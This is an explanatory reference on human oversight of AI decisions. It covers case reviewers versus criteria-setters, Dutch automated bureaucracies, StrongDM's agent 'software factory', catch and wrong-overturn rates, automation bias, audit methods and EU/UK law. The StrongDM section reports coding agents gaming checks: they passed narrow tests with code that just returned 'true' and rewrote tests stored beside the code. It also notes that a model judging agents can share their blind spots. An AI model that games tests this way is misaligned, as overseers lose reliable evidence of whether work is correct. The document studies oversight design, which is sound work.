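# Human review of AI decisions: removing people or having them set the criteria

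## Three places for people in an AI review process

Review means checking a case against criteria. A case is one item that an organisation has to decide, such as a claim, a grant application, a contract, a scientific paper or a change to a program's code. The criteria are the written rules, standards, thresholds or prompt text by which an AI decides cases. The check can come before a decision takes effect, as when an editor assesses a paper before publication, or afterwards, as when an auditor examines last year's claims. Until recently, people did most of the reading. An organisation that gives the reading to an AI has to decide what its people will do instead.

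People can stay in an AI review process as case reviewers, who read individual cases, or the AI's decisions on them, before the decisions take effect. They can instead become criteria-setters, who have the authority to write, change and withdraw the criteria for those decisions, and who test the criteria against real cases and rewrite them. The third option is for people to do neither.

Relocation and removal both end human reading of most cases. Relocation gives named people the job of setting, testing and correcting the criteria, while removal gives nobody a working part in that job. The two look the same to a claimant, who submits a claim and receives a letter without anyone at the agency having read either.

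A hypothetical agency decides 100,000 claims a year with an AI that is wrong on 2% of them. That makes 2,000 wrong decisions a year, or about eight among the 400 claims decided each working day. Case reviewers have to find those eight without overturning any of the 392 correct decisions. Criteria-setters have to work out why the eight went wrong and whether changing the criteria would prevent the same errors in future. If the agency has neither, it learns about its errors from the claimants who complain.

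### In, on, over and out of the loop

Writers on AI oversight usually describe a person's place in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in a case, produces an answer and moves to the next. They disagree on what prepositions such as "in" and "on" mean in these descriptions.

"In the loop" has the most stable meaning of the three terms. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), a framework for matching oversight to risk, uses it for people who guide or correct a system's outputs in real time. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, says that people who use the phrase often mean a gatekeeper, such as someone who inspects each line of code that a language model writes. Both descriptions fit a case reviewer.

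Kandikatla and Radeljić use "on the loop" differently from Morris. For them it means supervising a low-risk system that runs by itself, and stepping in when something looks wrong. Their example is an AI that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes the ones it cannot interpret to a person. Morris uses the phrase for building and changing the "harness", his name for the specifications, quality checks and workflow guidance that steer AI agents. Only his usage matches relocation, because it makes changing the criteria part of the person's job, while a supervisor in the first sense could work for years without changing any. An organisation that reports "humans on the loop" therefore tells outsiders very little unless it says which sense it means.

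Neither work uses the term "over the loop". The closest term is Kandikatla and Radeljić's "human in command", where people keep ultimate authority over a system's objectives. That sounds like a role for people who set the criteria and can stop the system. But in their example, a researcher approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks in a trial, which again means reading individual cases.

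"Out of the loop" is an even looser term, since it can mean removing people from the process or something close to moving them to another part of it. Morris separates a "why loop", in which people decide what they want and judge the working software, from a "how loop", in which someone or something builds it. When he puts humans outside the loop, they leave only the how loop. The security-software company StrongDM also says its process runs without humans in the loop, but in the same short text it says humans define what the software should do and which situations it must handle.

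### The older account: from caseworkers to system designers

Public agencies went through a version of this change long before language models. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) trace it through two Dutch agencies in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. They start from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term "street-level bureaucrat", which means a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over what they get or pay.

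The officials who awarded Dutch student grants had plenty of discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

Computers came in during the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A law of 1986 confirmed the next stage, which Bovens and Zouridis call a "screen-level" bureaucracy. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at an application only if the student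 lodged an objection. From about 1996 students began to enter their own data, and the clerks started to disappear too. In the resulting "system-level" bureaucracy, no official handles routine cases, and system designers have the central role that caseworkers once had.

Traffic fines changed in a similar way. Before 1990 a police officer, then a prosecutor, then a judge could each weigh the circumstances of a speeding offence. Afterwards a camera recorded the number plate and a computer issued a fixed fine. Under the new law, a prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine of a driver who proved that a road sign had been missing.

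The discretion passed to the people who turned the law into software, who had to choose definitions, make vague terms precise and decide how one process would feed into another. In the student grants system, an administrative court rejected their interpretation of the rules on travel expenses. An official who made the same mistake would have got only his own cases wrong. Bovens and Zouridis do see gains, since an official's prejudices no longer affect who gets a grant. But they worry about control, because the designers were in effect drafting rules and nobody had arranged to hold them accountable for it. They propose that parliament review the translation of law into software, that citizens have access to the decision trees, and that hardship clauses let people raise circumstances the software ignores.

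The 2002 paper limits its claim to large "decision-making factories" that apply detailed if-then rules, and leaves open whether it would hold for teaching, nursing or policing. Language models can read free text and apply looser standards than a decision tree can, so the claim probably covers more kinds of work now than it did in 2002.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) examined Dutch child benefit, where the computer made 77% of decisions in 2014, and income tax, where it decided some 90% of 11 million annual returns. Discretion had passed to the builders of these systems, who had become the new street-level bureaucrats, "although they never see an individual case". In both agencies, even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the old software around them. Managers checked how much the system produced but paid little attention to the content.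 At the traffic-fines agency, a group of developers in a building some distance from the main operation had no formal decision-making power but in practice steered much of the software's development.

So somebody did shape the criteria at these agencies. It would be generous to call that relocation.

### A working test for relocation

The following test is this reference's own, and none of the works cited here proposes it. An arrangement is relocation if it meets four conditions:

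1. A named person sets the criteria, and the criteria exist in writing.
2. That person has the knowledge and the authority to set them.
3. That person sees how cases turn out.
4. That person can change the system or stop it.

If a condition fails, the arrangement is removal to that extent.

The Dutch benefit and tax systems did badly in three ways. Their rules were in program code that nobody could pick out and read, which defeats the purpose of writing rules down. The designers did not see cases. Engineers understood the software, but ministers and senior managers had formal power over it.

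The words "to that extent" matter because most real arrangements will meet some conditions and miss others. Suppose the claims agency appoints an experienced claims manager who writes the criteria, signs them and can withdraw them, but who sees only monthly totals of claims paid and refused. The totals count wrongly and rightly refused claims together, so there could be 2,000 errors a year and the manager would have no way to identify any of them. The agency has moved people into writing the criteria but removed them from correcting those criteria.

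The test shows whether anyone can notice and fix a fault. A process that passes can still produce bad decisions, because a well-informed person can set bad criteria. Responsibility for the outcome has to be assigned separately.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who can access which computer systems, so its errors could be serious. Yet it forbids people to read individual cases, which here are code changes. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) writes that the rules of the AI team he founded with two colleagues in July 2025 forbid humans to write or review code.

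People write specifications and "scenarios", which are end-to-end stories of a user doing something with the product. Ordinary tests had proved too weak because agents could pass a narrow test with code that just returned "true", and could rewrite a test stored beside the code. The team therefore often keeps the scenarios outside the codebase. Agents write the software and run it through thousands of scenarios an hour, using working replicas of outside services such as Slack and Okta. A language model helps judge the results. The team measures success by "satisfaction", McCarthy's term for the fraction of observed scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user.

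StrongDM meets the first condition fairly well, because its specifications and scenarios are written criteria and identifiable people are in charge of them. But StrongDM's *The Principles* lets a project start from a few sentences or a screenshot, which leaves most of the criteria to the agents unless the scenarios supply the rest. The company seems aware of this weakness. StrongDM's *Shift Work* reserves hands-off runs for work whose specification is already complete, such as an internet standard with its test suite, or an existing program that agents must rebuild in another language. It also notes that a few sentences can describe what Instagram does but leave out the hard parts, such as security and performance at scale.

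As the company's chief technology officer, McCarthy clearly has the authority, but the knowledge may erode over time. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) warns that scrutiny may fade as confidence grows, along with the skills needed to catch a serious failure. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, argues more bluntly that people who stop reading their software will stop understanding it. That is plausible, but the Stanford critique was a forecast about a team that was then seven months old.

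StrongDM is weakest on the third condition. Its engineers watch a score that depends on a language model's judgement. The critique from Stanford Law School points out that this is circular, because a builder and an inspector that are the same kind of system can both miss the same fault. McCarthy doesn't report a defect rate or how often the model's verdicts agree with those of actual customers.

People do study the failures that the process detects. In *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (navan.dev, 2026), Navan Chauhan, another of the team's founders, advises tracing each failed run to the part of the process that caused it. If a change passed its tests but still broke the product's behaviour, the scenario was too weak and needs work. He also wants every change to come with evidence, including a failing run from before the change, a passing run from after it and a note of what remains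 uncertain. But a fault that passes both the scenarios and the judging model may well stay hidden until a customer runs into it.

People can also change or stop the system. StrongDM's *Factory* reserves human effort for specifying intent and for "systems-level correction". Chauhan's design on navan.dev has explicit stopping rules and lets an agent hand a question to a person when it cannot proceed safely. He prefers a hybrid in which obvious changes go through and risky ones wait for a human, which is less strict than StrongDM's published rule.

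The evidence, nearly all of it from StrongDM itself, suggests that the company has relocated people in the review process, with a real gap in how it meets the third condition. Its ban on code review does not settle whether it has relocated people or removed them.

### Whether a person must stay in every review

Morris argues for moving people out of line-by-line checking to improve both speed and quality. Agents write code faster than people can inspect it, so a person who insists on reading everything becomes the bottleneck. He compares this to an earlier change in software development, when developers who used to hand finished code to a separate testing team found that writing and running tests as they went caught problems sooner. He thinks agents also do better when they can check their own work against stated expectations. But he still wants people involved, because agents work more slowly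 and cost more in a messy codebase, and somebody has to tell them what good work looks like.

Morris's sharpest distinction is that a person in the loop fixes a bad output, while a person on the loop changes the harness that produced it. Suppose that 300 of the claims agency's 2,000 wrong decisions come from one badly worded sentence about late filing. A case reviewer who catches one of them has corrected one claim. A criteria-setter who rewrites the sentence can prevent all 300 next year, though a careless rewrite can cause 300 new errors. If the other 1,700 are scattered misreadings with no common cause, rewriting the criteria may do little for them, and someone would have to read each claim to notice the error. How far Morris's argument applies to another organisation depends largely on what share of its errors have a common cause, and he offers no measurements of that share for software.

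He expects agents to recommend improvements to their own harness, then score those recommendations, and eventually have high-scoring ones approved automatically. He grants that this might look a lot like humans out of the loop, and suspects it will happen for standard, frequent work. Once no person approves changes to the criteria, his proposal has turned into removing people, and it fails the first condition of the test, however good the results are.

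The opposing view is that a person must stay in every review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, report that guidelines from OWASP, a foundation for software security, and from Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system, require human review of every proposed code change, both for security and because a human needs to be responsible. A person who approves a change has taken some responsibility for it even if they noticed nothing, though Kandikatla and Radeljić repeat the warning that such a person can end up as a scapegoat for failures they had no means of seeing. The security argument, however, requires the reviewer to find faults that the AI missed. The best reason to expect this is that a person brings different assumptions and makes different mistakes.

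The practice developers report lies somewhere between the two camps. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large multinational company in July and August 2026. Of the 322 who answered a block of questions on how reviewing had changed, 71% agreed that their own review had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. These developers are still case reviewers, because they open each change and decide on it, so the shift is not relocation. They also described a heavier burden from AI-assisted code, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

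Those are self-reports from a single company, and they do not show how many faults the readers catch. The security case for keeping a person in every review depends on that number. A tired reader who approves whatever the AI proposes, a tendency usually called automation bias, satisfies the rule but adds no protection. Likewise, the harm from ending human review at the claims agency depends first on how many of the year's 2,000 wrong decisions its current readers correct.

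## Measuring what the existing human check catches

An organisation that plans to stop people reading cases should first find out what the reading achieves. Catching the AI's errors is only one reason to have people read cases.

### What a case reviewer is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles a person can have in an automated decision. They complain that policymakers who want a "human in the loop" rarely say which role they mean, so nobody can judge whether the person is useful. One reviewer often has several roles at once. This table takes its roles, but not its measures, from their paper.

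| Role | What the person is there to do | What an organisation could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong decisions, allow for unusual circumstances, counter bias | Errors corrected and errors introduced, overall and for each group of claimants |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | How quickly the person manages it in a drill |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | Whether the reasons match the real grounds, and whether claimants can use them to appeal |
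| Dignitary | Show respect by having a human deal with a human | Very little, beyond asking claimants |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Whether the person has the power, information and time to change it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has taken a precaution | Only that the person is there |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Time added to each case |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Number of jobs |
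| Interface | Link the system to the people who use it | Whether users get what they need |

Correction includes more than fixing factual mistakes. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment and assumes that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion should adjust the estimate. Such an adjustment can look like a mistake if compared only with the general rule, so anyone scoring a reviewer's changes needs the facts of each case as well as the written criteria.

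Giving reasons and protecting dignity are harder to test. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. A reviewer can supply reasons, but one who doesn't know why the AI refused a claim can only make up an explanation afterwards. People who believe that dignity entitles a claimant to a human decision-maker will want to keep one however few errors that person catches. But it is hard to see how a reviewer who never opened the claim shows the claimant any respect. Some reviewers are there mainly to absorb blame, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

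Even for error correction, published figures can be hard to interpret. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and began taking their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, against 44% where a person had reviewed them. The reviewers could have caught most of the wrong accusations or none of them, depending on which cases they were sent. Suppose they saw the same mix of accusations as the machine handled alone, and never dropped a correct one. Out of every 100 accusations, 93 would be wrong and 7 right. For errors to make up 44% of what was left, the reviewers must have dropped all but five or six of the 93, a catch rate of about 94%. But if the agency sent its staff better-founded accusations, of which 44% were wrong to begin with,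 the reviewers may have caught no errors.

### Catch rate and wrong-overturn rate

The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that case reviewers correct. The wrong-overturn rate is the share of its right decisions that they change to wrong ones. Even a tiny wrong-overturn rate can add many errors, because a reasonably good AI makes far more right decisions than wrong ones.

In the claims agency example, the AI makes 2,000 errors a year on 100,000 claims. If the reviewers have a catch rate of 30% and a wrong-overturn rate of 0.5%, they correct 600 of those errors but also overturn 490 of the 98,000 right decisions. That leaves 2,000 − 600 + 490 = 1,890 errors, so the reviewers change 1,090 decisions to remove a net 110 errors.

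The first row of the next table repeats this result, and the others vary the rates.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Wrong-overturn rate | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors remaining | Compared with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 0.5% | 600 | 490 | 1,890 | 110 fewer |
| 2% | 60% | 0.5% | 1,200 | 490 | 1,290 | 710 fewer |
| 2% | 30% | 0.1% | 600 | 98 | 1,498 | 502 fewer |
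| 2% | 30% | 1% | 600 | 980 | 2,380 | 380 more |
| 1% | 30% | 0.5% | 300 | 495 | 1,195 | 195 more |
| 10% | 30% | 0.5% | 3,000 | 450 | 7,450 | 2,550 fewer |

In general, if the AI's error rate is *e*, the catch rate is *c* and the wrong-overturn rate is *w*, the share of decisions that are wrong after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. Review reduces the number of errors only if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. The catch rate therefore has to be more than 49 times the wrong-overturn rate if the AI errs on 2% of claims, and more than 99 times if it errs on 1%. The agency's reviewers have a catch rate 60 times their wrong-overturn rate, so they reduce errors with the first AI and increase them with the second.

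The reviewers are the same in both cases. An agency that measured its reviewers two years ago and has since switched to a better model doesn't know whether they still help. The results may be worse than the table suggests, because the errors a better model still makes are probably harder to spot, which would also lower the catch rate.

The table counts all errors equally, but they are rarely equally serious. If most of the 600 corrections reverse wrongful refusals, and most of the 490 new errors pay small sums to people who weren't entitled to them, the reviewers do much more good than the net reduction of 110 errors suggests. If most of the corrections instead stop small overpayments, and most of the new errors are wrongful refusals, the reviewers do harm.

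At six minutes a claim, reading also takes the agency 10,000 hours a year, or about 91 hours for each net error prevented.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Reviewers' catch rate could be as low as 30%, and the usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, report that psychologists see it mainly as a problem of attention. Tiredness, a heavy workload, a complicated task or a poorly designed screen can cause it, and whether reviewers are accountable for the result also affects it.

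The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the organisation that uses the system controls the workload. A provider's warning in the manual won't help a reviewer whose organisation gives them 80 claims to finish by five o'clock.

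*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error caused by the bias. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. At the claims agency, a reviewer who confirms a wrongful refusal makes an error of commission. A reviewer who overlooks a forged receipt because the AI did not flag it makes an error of omission.

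Experiments show that the size of the effect depends heavily on who is checking and under what conditions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. The experiment tested only errors of commission. Calculating a catch rate from figures like these requires counting only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

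The effort a correction takes also affects whether people make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. Many organisations build this extra work into their software. If approving a claim takes one click and overturning it takes a written justification, the agency is discouraging the corrections it wants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that where employers judge staff by how many cases they finish, overriding the system should not damage anyone's career.

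Some of the laboratory evidence probably exaggerates the problem, perhaps because many of the people who accepted wrong answers had no reason to check them. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without such evidence used experts on tasks that fitted their own work.

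*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who see algorithmic risk scores, also finds no sign that judges rely too much on the scores. The first reasonably large randomised trial in real courts, with a sample of 1,891, detected no effect of the scores on its main outcomes. That is reassuring about automation bias, but the result would be the same whether judges ignored the scores or weighed them carefully and usually agreed with them.

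Experts may also get worse with practice. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, summarises his own experiments, in which getting direct answers from a system led people to rely on it more over time. When the system later went wrong, they were less able to notice even obvious errors. This is an opinion piece without figures, so readers can't tell from it how large the decline is. If he is right, though, testing reviewers in their first week will overstate how well they perform after a year.

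One remedy is to have people decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who did this relied on the AI less. Explanations are less dependable because they can make people rely on the AI more, though they help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can push people too far the other way, so that they discount good advice. The claims agency can tolerate little of this, because at its current catch rate, a rise in the wrong-overturn rate from 0.5% to just over 0.6% would cancel the whole benefit of review.

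### When people make good output worse

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with an AI against each working alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to outperform both where people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, which is what case reviewers do. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested systems much weaker than current ones.

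Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found something similar with language models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, such as evaluating vendor contracts or analysing test results. Merali randomly assigned each participant to one of 13 models or to no AI. Graders with more than five years' experience marked the work out of 7, and a mark of 5 or more doubled the participant's pay.

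On analysis and writing tasks, people averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it. Which model they used made no detectable difference. The models' unaided answers did improve, though, by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the most capable models averaged above 6. People therefore raised weak drafts, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 on their own, to about 4.3, but those with the best models handed in work that scored well below what the model produced alone.

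Merali concludes from averages that people actively degraded the best answers and pulled them back towards their own standard. But some participants may have given the model only part of the task or, as Merali also suggests, stopped once the work seemed good enough.

The participants were producing work with a chatbot, not checking finished decisions, so the experiment measured neither a catch rate nor a wrong-overturn rate. It does make a high wrong-overturn rate more plausible. A claims reviewer who is less accurate than the AI and feels free to substitute their own judgement could easily overturn more correct decisions than incorrect ones.

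### Review at a company that doubled its output

The largest body of data on what happens to human review in a working organisation comes from software development. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied an unnamed company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Output was the number of code changes each engineer had accepted, or "merged", into the company's software. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

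The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of changes carried its AI label, and there were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

Under this load, the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People continued to approve about half of all changes without writing anything. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before.

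Because the total number of changes grew so much, these percentages understate how much code went in unread. If the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, the number of such changes grew roughly ninefold, while the number with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds. Reviewers were doing more work than before, but on these figures about 40% of the extra changes still got no human review.

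The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. A rise would have been the obvious sign that the software had got worse. He and colleagues also looked at whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase after an AI-written change than after another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests they were simply busier.

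He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say explicitly that it cannot rule out a loss of quality. Reverts and quick fixes show up within days or weeks, so they don't capture faults that nobody has found yet, failures in live use, or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The changes labelled as AI may also have been safer ones, which would need undoing less often anyway. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, but the number of all changes rose 1.8 times, which diluted the share of reverts. He and colleagues also could not tell whether a given bug fix repaired a particular earlier change.

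Reverts are also an imperfect measure, because someone has to notice a fault before they can undo the change that caused it, and fewer people were now reading the code.

No catch rate is available from before June 2025. If human reviewers caught very few faults even then, that would explain why reverts stayed flat when they read less. If they caught many, either the automated reviewers have taken over that work or the damage hasn't surfaced yet. The company could have distinguished between these explanations by testing its human reviewers before it began to rely on them less.

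Human review doesn't always decline in this way. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked at public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Among merged changes written by AI agents, the share that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the share for changes written by people. But they also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

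Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a review. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. A claims agency faces the same choice when the clerk who enters a claim also approves the AI's decision on it.

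### How to test a check

Most organisations already know their override rate, the share of the AI's decisions that reviewers change. A low rate may mean that the AI is accurate, as people often assume, but reviewers who approve everything without reading also produce one. The rate also doesn't show how many of the changes were correct. The claims agency's reviewers change 1,090 decisions a year, or 1.09%. A team that corrected 1,000 of the AI's 2,000 errors and spoiled 90 right decisions would have the same rate and leave 1,090 errors. A team with that rate could also leave 2,890 errors, if it corrected only 100 and spoiled 990 right decisions.

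**Re-deciding the overrides.** The cheapest useful test is to have experienced people re-decide a random sample of the decisions that reviewers changed, without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided. At the agency, they would find that about 55% of the changes were right. This percentage is enough to show whether review reduces errors, because the net effect is the number of right changes minus wrong ones. The agency would need a sample of about 400 overrides to be confident that its reviewers did more good than harm, because with 200 the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

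**Planted errors.** Re-deciding the overrides says nothing about errors that the reviewers let through. For those, the agency can put claims with known wrong decisions into the reviewers' normal queue and count how many they correct. It might work like this:

1. Collect real errors that the AI has made in the past, with the personal details changed. Errors that someone invents for the test tend to be too easy.
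2. Have several experienced people confirm independently that each decision is wrong.
3. Mix the claims into the queue at a low rate. A hundred in a year's 100,000 claims barely changes how often reviewers meet an error. A hundred in one week would put them on their guard.
4. Tell reviewers that tests happen, but not which claims are tests.
5. Make sure that the software stops every planted decision before it reaches a real claimant or a bank account.

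If reviewers correct 30 of the 100 planted errors, the true catch rate probably lies between about 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to show that they miss most errors. If the agency plants errors it learned about from appeals, most will probably be wrongful refusals, since people seldom complain about money they should not have received. Spatola's finding is a reason to repeat the test on people who have used the system for months. The known-wrong cases that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends for overseers' training are useful practice but a poor test, because trainees expect to find something wrong.

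Planting correct decisions works less well for measuring how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. At a true rate of 0.5%, reviewers would wrongly overturn about five in every thousand planted decisions, but the count could easily be two or ten by chance. The agency would learn more by re-deciding the cases where reviewers overrode the AI.

In **blind re-decision**, second readers decide a sample of claims that reviewers have approved, without seeing either earlier answer. This catches kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but it is slow. At the agency, about 1.4% of approved decisions are wrong, so 500 claims would contain about seven errors. If the second readers get 3% of claims wrong themselves, they will also produce about fifteen false alarms, which a third person will have to separate from the real errors. Once people no longer read every case, organisations can use the same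 method on live decisions as a blind sample audit.

A variation measures automation bias directly. The agency gives claims that the AI got wrong to two groups of reviewers and shows only one group the AI's answer. Suppose 70% of reviewers decide correctly without the answer and 30% with it. Then the reviewers can judge these claims, but seeing the AI's answer makes them less accurate. Having them record a decision before they see it might recover much of the lost accuracy. If both groups score 30%, that change is unlikely to help, and the agency needs better-trained reviewers or clearer criteria. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one can rarely prove automation bias from a single decision, so this comparison needs many claims.

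**Time per case.** Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look at the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. Six reviewers working seven hours each can give 400 claims a day a little over six minutes apiece. If a careful reading takes fifteen minutes, the agency knows from this alone that most claims aren't getting one. A long time is much weaker evidence that a claim was read carefully, because the claim can sit open while the reviewer is at lunch. The result also depends on which period the organisation measures. He et al. measured the time from the first human review of a code change until it was merged or closed, which includes waiting as well as reading.

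All of these tests except the timing assume that somebody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example where that is doubtful. An AI picks three of ten women and four of ten men for job interviews. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the system provider's fairness standard of 80%. A supervisor who looks at the candidates may still think the selection was fair, and a court might apply a different standard. For decisions like these, an organisation should first have several experienced people decide the same cases independently and measure how often they agree. If they agree only 80% of the time, a reviewer who departs from one person's answer on a fifth of the cases may not be making mistakes.

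The agency should also calculate both rates separately for different kinds of claim, because reviewers can reduce errors on one kind and add them on another. Suppose that 90,000 of its claims are routine and the AI gets 450 of them wrong. The reviewers correct 50 of these errors but overturn 441 right decisions, a net increase of 391 errors. The other 10,000 claims are complicated, and the AI gets 1,550 of them wrong. The reviewers correct 550 of these errors and overturn only 49 right decisions, a net reduction of 501. The totals are still 600 corrections and 490 new errors. But if the reviewers read only the complicated claims, 1,499 errors would remain instead of 1,890, and they would have a tenth as many claims to read.

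## Deciding which cases a person must still read

The claims agency has a good reason to stop having people review routine claims, since its reviewers do more harm than good on them. But that reason alone isn't enough to justify leaving 90,000 claims a year to the AI, because the law requires human involvement in some decisions and the agency may owe some claimants a hearing even if it would not change the result.

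### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone's benefit claim has such an effect. Accepting a change to a program's code normally doesn't, because it isn't a decision about a person.

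An organisation may decide by machine alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain safeguards of its own.

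Much therefore depends on the word "solely". EU regulators' joint guidelines warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement" to escape the article, and call for oversight that is more than a token gesture. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) says reviewers should be able to consider all the relevant facts, including those the algorithm never processed. For instance, an algorithm might draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated even though a person approved it.

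The Court of Justice of the European Union broadened Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score for how likely that person was to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An insurer that buys fraud scores from a vendor therefore can't assume that having its own staff handle claims takes the process outside Article 22. If they refuse nearly every claim with a high score, the score itself may count as the automated decision.

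On this reading, setting the criteria does not count as human involvement, because the person who sets them never considers the individual claimant. The claims agency could still lawfully move its people from reading claims to setting criteria, but only under one of the three exceptions. For a public agency, that probably means legislation authorising automated decisions.

### The United Kingdom's replacement for Article 22

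The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

An organisation may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. It must tell people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But it may use special categories of data, such as health records, in a solely automated decision only if it has either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual or legal basis. An agency that decides disability claims from medical files therefore has less freedom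 to automate than one that decides claims for lost luggage.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, comes close to ruling on whether setting criteria counts as meaningful involvement. According to its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), designing or building a system doesn't count, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Occasional spot checks don't count either, since they leave some decisions unchecked. A person with the training to understand each decision and the authority to change it has to assess it before it takes effect. A blind sample audit could therefore fail this test even if it revealed a great deal about the agency's errors.

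The ICO does accept that a person can sometimes make a decision by setting a rule in advance. If a business decides which payment cards it accepts, software that rejects the others is only applying that decision. By the same reasoning, software that refuses every claim filed after a fixed date might not be making a decision of its own. But a language model that judges whether a claimant had a good excuse for filing late is evaluating that person, however carefully someone wrote its instructions. The ICO's reasoning seems to cover only criteria that require no judgement, and few organisations would need an AI to apply those.

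This guidance could change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft for consultation, dated 31 March 2026. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement.

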